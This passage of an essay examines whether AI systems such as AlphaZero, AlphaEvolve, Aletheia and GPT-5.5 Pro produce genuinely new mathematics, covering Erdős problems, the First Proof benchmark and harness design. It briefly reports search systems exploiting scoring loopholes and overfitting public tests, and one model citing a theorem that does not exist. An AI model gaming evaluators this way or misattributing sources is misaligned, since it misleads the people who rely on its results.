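AlphaZero, from 2017, started with the rules of chess and random play. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. Training adjusted the network to match the search and the results of its games against itself. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player without learning from human games. Systems like this are the main precedent for Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience.

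AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated matrix multiplication as a single-player game. The board is a table of numbers that defines the multiplication, with 4,096 entries for 4×4 matrices. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the aim is to make every entry zero in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a 47-move solution in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but it didn't beat 49 moves in ordinary arithmetic.

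AlphaTensor searched without human examples, unlike AlphaEvolve, but both found the same kind of solution, a list of products that we can check by multiplying out. We can't tell from either list whether human code helped to find it. Dumas and colleagues point out that Strassen's method, several others found by people, and AlphaEvolve's all have symmetries, which are transformations that only shuffle the products.

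AlphaTensor had no human examples to learn from, but the sample is biased because people chose the game. They already knew that a way of multiplying matrices corresponds to a way of breaking up this table. AlphaTensor depended on that human concept and could only find solutions of that form.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess is a better test because its rules don't define a good plan. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

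They treated a concept as a direction among the numbers inside the network. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that distinguished them at every move. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so the concepts were likely to be difficult.

Most of the candidates described a single position or something people already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated each concept, and tested whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's positions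 than to the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each round | Correct before | Correct after |
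|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Altogether, the four grandmasters answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the grandmasters would have improved by practising on other positions. The results make it plausible that they learned something from AlphaZero, but the study is too small to show how much.

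In one example, the natural move is to bring White's bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and slowly build an advantage. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but they rarely do either in this way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

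Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against human principles. They suspect that players learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero never formed these habits. If so, the grandmasters already knew the familiar concepts but gave the combination too low a probability. This fits the second view better than the third. It also resembles the primitive-set problem, where people had always started with the largest prime factor.

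But the method favoured this result. A concept had to correspond to a simple direction in the network, be teachable from examples, and make sense to a grandmaster without new vocabulary. An alien idea could easily have been among the 97.6% the researchers threw out. The study therefore provides examples of learning without human data that led to recombination, but it can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts of another kind.

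### What a numerical score makes possible

AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve both need a person to supply a reliable measure of success. A search that recombines existing code also works much better if the measure rewards partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. If the score is the number of touching pairs, moving two cylinders closer together doesn't raise the score until they touch. When the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, the search was faster and more successful, because it could progress through many small steps that the model had a fair chance of finding, rather than one improbable jump.

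Programs are well suited to recombination because we can often change one part and still run the whole. Partial credit is also easier to give for programs than for proofs. But a program that we can only mark as working or broken is no easier to improve step by step than a proof, so whether we can give partial credit matters more than whether we are grading a program or a proof.

This restricts what the loops can do. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, says that AlphaEvolve will probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that can be posed as problems to solve with code. Even on those tasks, a search can exploit mistakes in the scoring. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points, a program can get a high score with a function that becomes negative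 between them. Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly saw their system exploit such loopholes. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, two of the four systems did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones for at least 30% of the problems.

Writing a good score can therefore take longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours, but their problems came from mathematics, where the goal is often already precise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for. They discovered some of the necessary constraints only after seeing solutions that violated them.

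## Whether the solutions were unwritten and the bound was in force

Before we treat a model's solution as evidence about recombination, we have to check whether a human had already written it, because a copied program can score well and Lean accepts copied proofs as well as original ones. We also have to check what produced the solution. A frontier system in 2026 is a heavily trained model that may also use tools, run many copies of itself and get advice from mathematicians, so its success may be weak evidence of what its base model could reach.

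### Open problems that somebody had solved

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then searched for more. Their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems that had already been solved but that the website still showed as open, and ten others with partial progress in the literature. GPT-5 helped identify the first ten as solved, but it hadn't proved any of them.

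According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the website's label "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. Erdős scattered his problems over many papers, and people who solved one didn't always know he had posed it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

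Those ten cases were retrieval, which is easy to tell from proof once you look at what the model wrote. It's harder when a model works out a solution that turns out to exist already. Problem 1089 asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, produced a correct answer. Human auditors then found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles the question, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that it was one of Erdős's. (Scientific American credits the model with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, class the result as a rediscovery.)

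Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had taken its rediscovered solutions directly from the literature. But a model can reproduce something from its training text without any trace in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism", and nobody has a reliable test for it.

People have announced new solutions too early several times. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

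Terence Tao started a public log of AI contributions to the problems. By February 2026, it listed about 100 whose status AI had helped change to solved, mostly through literature search. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects 50 claims about open problems, likewise warns against reading its list as a count of problems AI has solved.

### How the number of new results shrank

Google DeepMind's sorting of Aletheia's answers shows how much checking a claim of novelty takes. In December 2025, Aletheia attempted all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Its built-in verifier kept 212 answers as possibly correct, and people could definitively grade 200 of them.

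| What the graders found | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Aletheia located a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia found a solution, and people later found one in print | 3 |
| Apparently new solution to part of a problem | 3 |
| Apparently new solution to a whole problem | 2 |

Thirteen answers were therefore useful, five of them new and eight already known. The 6.5% success rate mentioned earlier is 13 out of the 200 graded answers. Thirteen is under 2% of all 700 problems, but nobody graded the answers the verifier rejected, and some of those may have been right.

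The team counted nine new solutions before its last round of checks, in which it searched the literature further and consulted outside experts. By 11 February Google DeepMind (2026) counted four, and Quanta Magazine gives the final split as four new and nine old. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty because more searching can reveal that a solution classed as new is old, but not the reverse. They found searching the literature harder than checking the mathematics. A formal proof doesn't show whether a solution is new, so the solutions that another DeepMind team's agent found in May to nine of 353 problems need the same checks.

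Feng and colleagues also think it highly plausible that people had found the remaining solutions years earlier but never published them because they didn't seem important. None of the five amounts to a research paper on its own, and one of the two complete solutions follows immediately from published results. A proof that nobody bothered to write down still counts as unwritten, but it is poor evidence that a model has gone beyond what people could easily do.

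This explanation doesn't work for the unit distance conjecture. People had worked on it for decades, and anyone who disproved it would have had strong reason to announce it. Nine mathematicians, several of them specialists, examined the disproof and knew of no earlier one. Fewer people had worked on the primitive-set conjecture, but Jared Lichtman, who held the previous record, was among those who checked the new proof. A lost solution is much less likely for these conjectures than for an obscure problem that perhaps one person had looked up.

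### Questions with unpublished answers

Another way to rule out copying is to choose questions whose answers have never been public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They put their proofs, each about five pages or less, online in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

Even these precautions left some gaps. The organisers had tried questions on commercial models beforehand with data sharing turned off, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, had also forgotten about a partial proof on his personal website, which the Wayback Machine had archived and contestants quickly found.

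The Harvard Mathematics Department says that the models together solved at least six of the ten questions, and that it was sometimes hard to separate their work from that of the mathematicians coaching them. OpenAI considered at least five of its own proofs likely to be correct and withdrew its claim to a sixth. It also acknowledged that people had interacted with the models during the process.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. In April they tried the candidate problems on several models under terms that prevented the companies from keeping the data. They dropped two problems because the models' answers or searches showed that published results nearly solved them. Given 30 minutes per attempt, none of the models solved any of the remaining ten. At the end of May, four systems had 24 hours to work on all ten without human help. About 30 specialists then graded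 the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections. The last three columns follow from the verdicts and costs in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A harness is code that calls a model many times and organises its work.

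| System | Main model | Solutions submitted | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (harness) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems produced passing solutions to seven problems. Strictly speaking, a system that rediscovers the organisers' proof hasn't produced an unwritten solution, because a human had already written it down in private. But the system couldn't have read that proof, so it couldn't have copied it. On problems 3, 5 and 9, some solutions took a different route from the human one, so perhaps no human had written those proofs, even in private.

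Problem 5 is the best example. The question is whether a randomly disturbed heat equation, with an extra force concentrated at a single value, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil's proof uses a published estimate, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from theirs and establishes a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The proof is again a new combination of known tools, and this time we can be nearly certain that the answer wasn't in the training data.

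Problem 2 shows that an unpublished answer doesn't guarantee originality. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. He said he would be wildly impressed by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil followed parts of that proof line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing him.

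No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which needed a new way to tell apart two similar questions about stretching rectangles. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof relied on an equivalent theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

Systems outside the official test have since tried the same ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one of them, Ansatz, passed all ten, but a model verified nine of these passes and the tenth was only a partial result. The human solutions were also public by then, so Ansatz could have copied them.

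The organisers released a third batch of problems on 14 October. The human proofs are up to twelve pages long, and wrong answers can receive negative marks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling this batch with the second because both the problems and the scoring changed.

All three batches require proofs of statements that somebody has already formulated. The organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether a system can produce useful definitions or conjectures, so First Proof provides little evidence about the view that the bound lies in concepts.

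### What else went into the successes

A new proof from a frontier system refutes the claim that such systems can only return what people have written, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on human text could have produced the proof. Several other factors could have contributed to the result, and each would change the calculation differently.

Reward training can make decisive moves more likely, as in the earlier example where it took a proof from about 60 bits to 40.

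Text written by models can do something similar before reward training begins. Suppose a model makes an unusual move once in 1,000 attempts. A laboratory that samples half a million attempts and keeps the successful ones gets up to 500 examples of the move, which may be more than people have ever published. If the next base model learns from these examples, the move is no longer rare, and what the base model can do no longer depends on human text alone. Published AI proofs have the same effect, since any model trained on the web of late 2026 can learn from the unit distance disproof.

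Tools can give the model information it didn't have. The second-batch systems could download papers while they worked, so a lemma in a proof may come from a search instead of the model's memory. A program can also test millions of cases, as in the AlphaEvolve runs. The model could have a negligible chance of writing a counterexample directly but be quite likely to write a program that finds it.

Running many copies of a model produces more attempts, and having the copies criticise one another lets the system keep the better parts. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30% of the theorems in TCS-Bench directly and 54% inside a harness of the same name as the paper. TCS-Bench is a set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. An automatic grader marked the proofs, so the exact figures may be off, but the gap is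 large. The gain in First Proof was smaller. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on its own, at about 27 times the total cost, and lost one to a technical fault.

Human guidance may be the hardest factor to measure. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about one of Yurii Nesterov's optimisation methods. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that the model kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful correct steps. He kept the correct parts, fed them back and asked again. If someone in his position picks the most promising of eight partial results at each of ten stages, the choices can supply up to 30 bits, enough to raise a one-in-a-billion chance to near certainty. The mathematician Ravi Vakil, who worked with a version of Gemini, wondered whether a key idea had come from his team or from the model.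 The same question applies to Levent Alpöge's guidance in the Riemann proof.

A person can help without contributing any mathematics. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Such a prompt contains no information about the proof, but it can make the right steps more likely. A model that fails with a discouraging prompt may therefore be able to solve the same problem with a different one.

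The laboratories could separate these factors by publishing pass@k for their systems' base models on the problems the systems solved, but they haven't. The pass@k studies described earlier cover small models on problems with known answers, while the open-problem results come from large systems whose training is secret, so the two kinds of evidence can't separate the factors even when combined.

### A second model finds the unit distance argument

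Lin and colleagues, mainly at Google Research, came closest to replicating the result. They gave the unit distance problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro inside Stellar Colosseum after OpenAI's disproof became public, but with internet access switched off. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, including the towers of number fields.

The harness works in stages:

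1. Many copies of the model propose strategies in parallel. Each has to name the lemmas it needs and the step most likely to fail.
2. Other copies look for counterexamples and gaps, and the system attaches their criticisms to the proposals.
3. Further copies each receive a random handful of proposals with their criticisms and merge them. This repeats until one proposal is left.
4. If the strategy is definite enough, the system divides it into sections and tries to prove each one. Otherwise it goes back to exploring.
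5. Reviewers check the whole argument. The next round starts with the rejected draft, the objections and a shared store of useful lemmas and failed approaches.

The system therefore builds on its earlier progress, as a mathematician does over weeks of work, instead of trying to produce a complete proof in one answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that merging can lose an unusual strategy when most of the proposals are variants of one idea. If 16 copies each receive five of 32 proposals, each proposal has about a 7% chance of reaching no copy. A bigger danger is that a copy receives the unusual proposal but selects the common idea instead.

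Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have been trained on OpenAI's proof. First Proof's organisers were already using the model between 23 and 30 April, and OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May, so that version's training text can't have included the announcement. A later version could have been trained on the proof only if Google updated the model under the same name before Lin and colleagues ran it. The training text may well have included the same earlier papers on towers of fields that OpenAI's model seems to have drawn on.

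The run is good evidence that finding the strategy didn't depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's unreleased model, because a publicly available model from another company also found it. It is weaker evidence that such a model can complete the proof, because Lin and colleagues describe the draft as pursuing an explicit bound and don't report that mathematicians have verified it.

The success rate we can infer for such a run depends on how many runs the researchers tried. If this was the only one, we can be 95% confident that at least 5% of such runs would find the strategy. If it was the best of 100, that minimum falls to about 0.05%. The researchers also knew that a solution existed, which gave them a reason to continue for 15 rounds when others might have stopped after three.

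We can learn very little from the run about a base model in the sense used here. Lin and colleagues call Gemini 3.1 Pro their base model, but they mean the model that the harness calls, which Google had already trained far beyond predicting text. Each run also uses a lot of sampling. A tree that starts with 32 proposals and merges them in the layers Lin and colleagues used for TCS-Bench produces 62 texts, so 15 rounds would produce 930, not counting criticisms or proofs. The trained model could find the strategy with that much organised search, but we don't know whether the same network could have found it before its reward training.

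### Measuring a proof one move at a time

A direct test would measure how likely the base model was to produce each decisive step in a verified new proof. Sampling complete proofs won't work if the base model succeeds once in ten million attempts, but estimating the probability of each step separately takes much less compute.

The researchers would need a base model whose training text predates the proof's publication and, ideally, contains little text written by other models. Specialists would divide the proof into its key steps, such as "look for a counterexample" or "let the degree of the field grow". For each step, the researchers would give the model the problem and everything established before it, sample several thousand continuations, and count how many contain the step in any wording. They would then repeat the measurements on the same model after reward training.

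The numbers might look like this. They are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for the hints discussed earlier.

| Decisive move | Base model | Bits | After reward training | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.7 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2% | 5.6 | 30% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 5% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.3 | 80% | 0.3 |
| All five | 1 in 8.3 million | 23.0 | 1 in 208 | 7.7 |

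In this example, a million samples from the base model would probably miss the proof, while a few hundred from the trained model would probably find it. Reward training would have brought the proof into the model's effective support. If the base model had needed only ten bits, training would only have made a proof it could already reach more likely. If both models had needed 60 bits, the proof would be due to the tools, the harness or the people. About 10,000 samples per move would be enough to estimate these figures, because even the rarest move would appear around ten times.

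If a move never turns up in 10,000 attempts, that shows only, with 95% confidence, that the move is worth at least 11.7 bits. To set an upper limit, the researchers can write out the move in many ways and add up the probabilities the model gives these texts. The move's true probability is at least that total, so the negative base-2 logarithm of the total is the most bits the move can be worth.

The way the researchers present the earlier part of the proof could distort the result. A paragraph that introduces exactly the right notation may reveal the next step, so the researchers should give the model only the facts established so far, in neutral wording. The product also covers only one proof, so if the model could reach the theorem by other arguments, its chance of solving the problem is higher than the figure in the table. A trained model often tries an idea, abandons it and returns to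 it later, so for that model it makes more sense to count how often the idea appears in the reasoning and remains in the final answer.

The test also needs a comparison with human work. Every new proof contains surprising moves, so a score of 23 bits would mean little if recent human proofs of similar theorems typically scored 25 bits under the same base model. Wu and colleagues took a step toward such a test when they measured perplexity and found that one stronger model's reasoning became less likely after reward training. But they averaged over every token, so a decisive move counted no more than a line of routine algebra.

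First Proof has already published much of the material for such a test. On 10 June it released the human solutions, the AI solutions and the systems' logs for its second batch, along with the referees' reports on which ideas were new. Anyone could run the measurements on an open model whose base and trained versions are both public, such as Qwen2.5. Only OpenAI can run them on the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.
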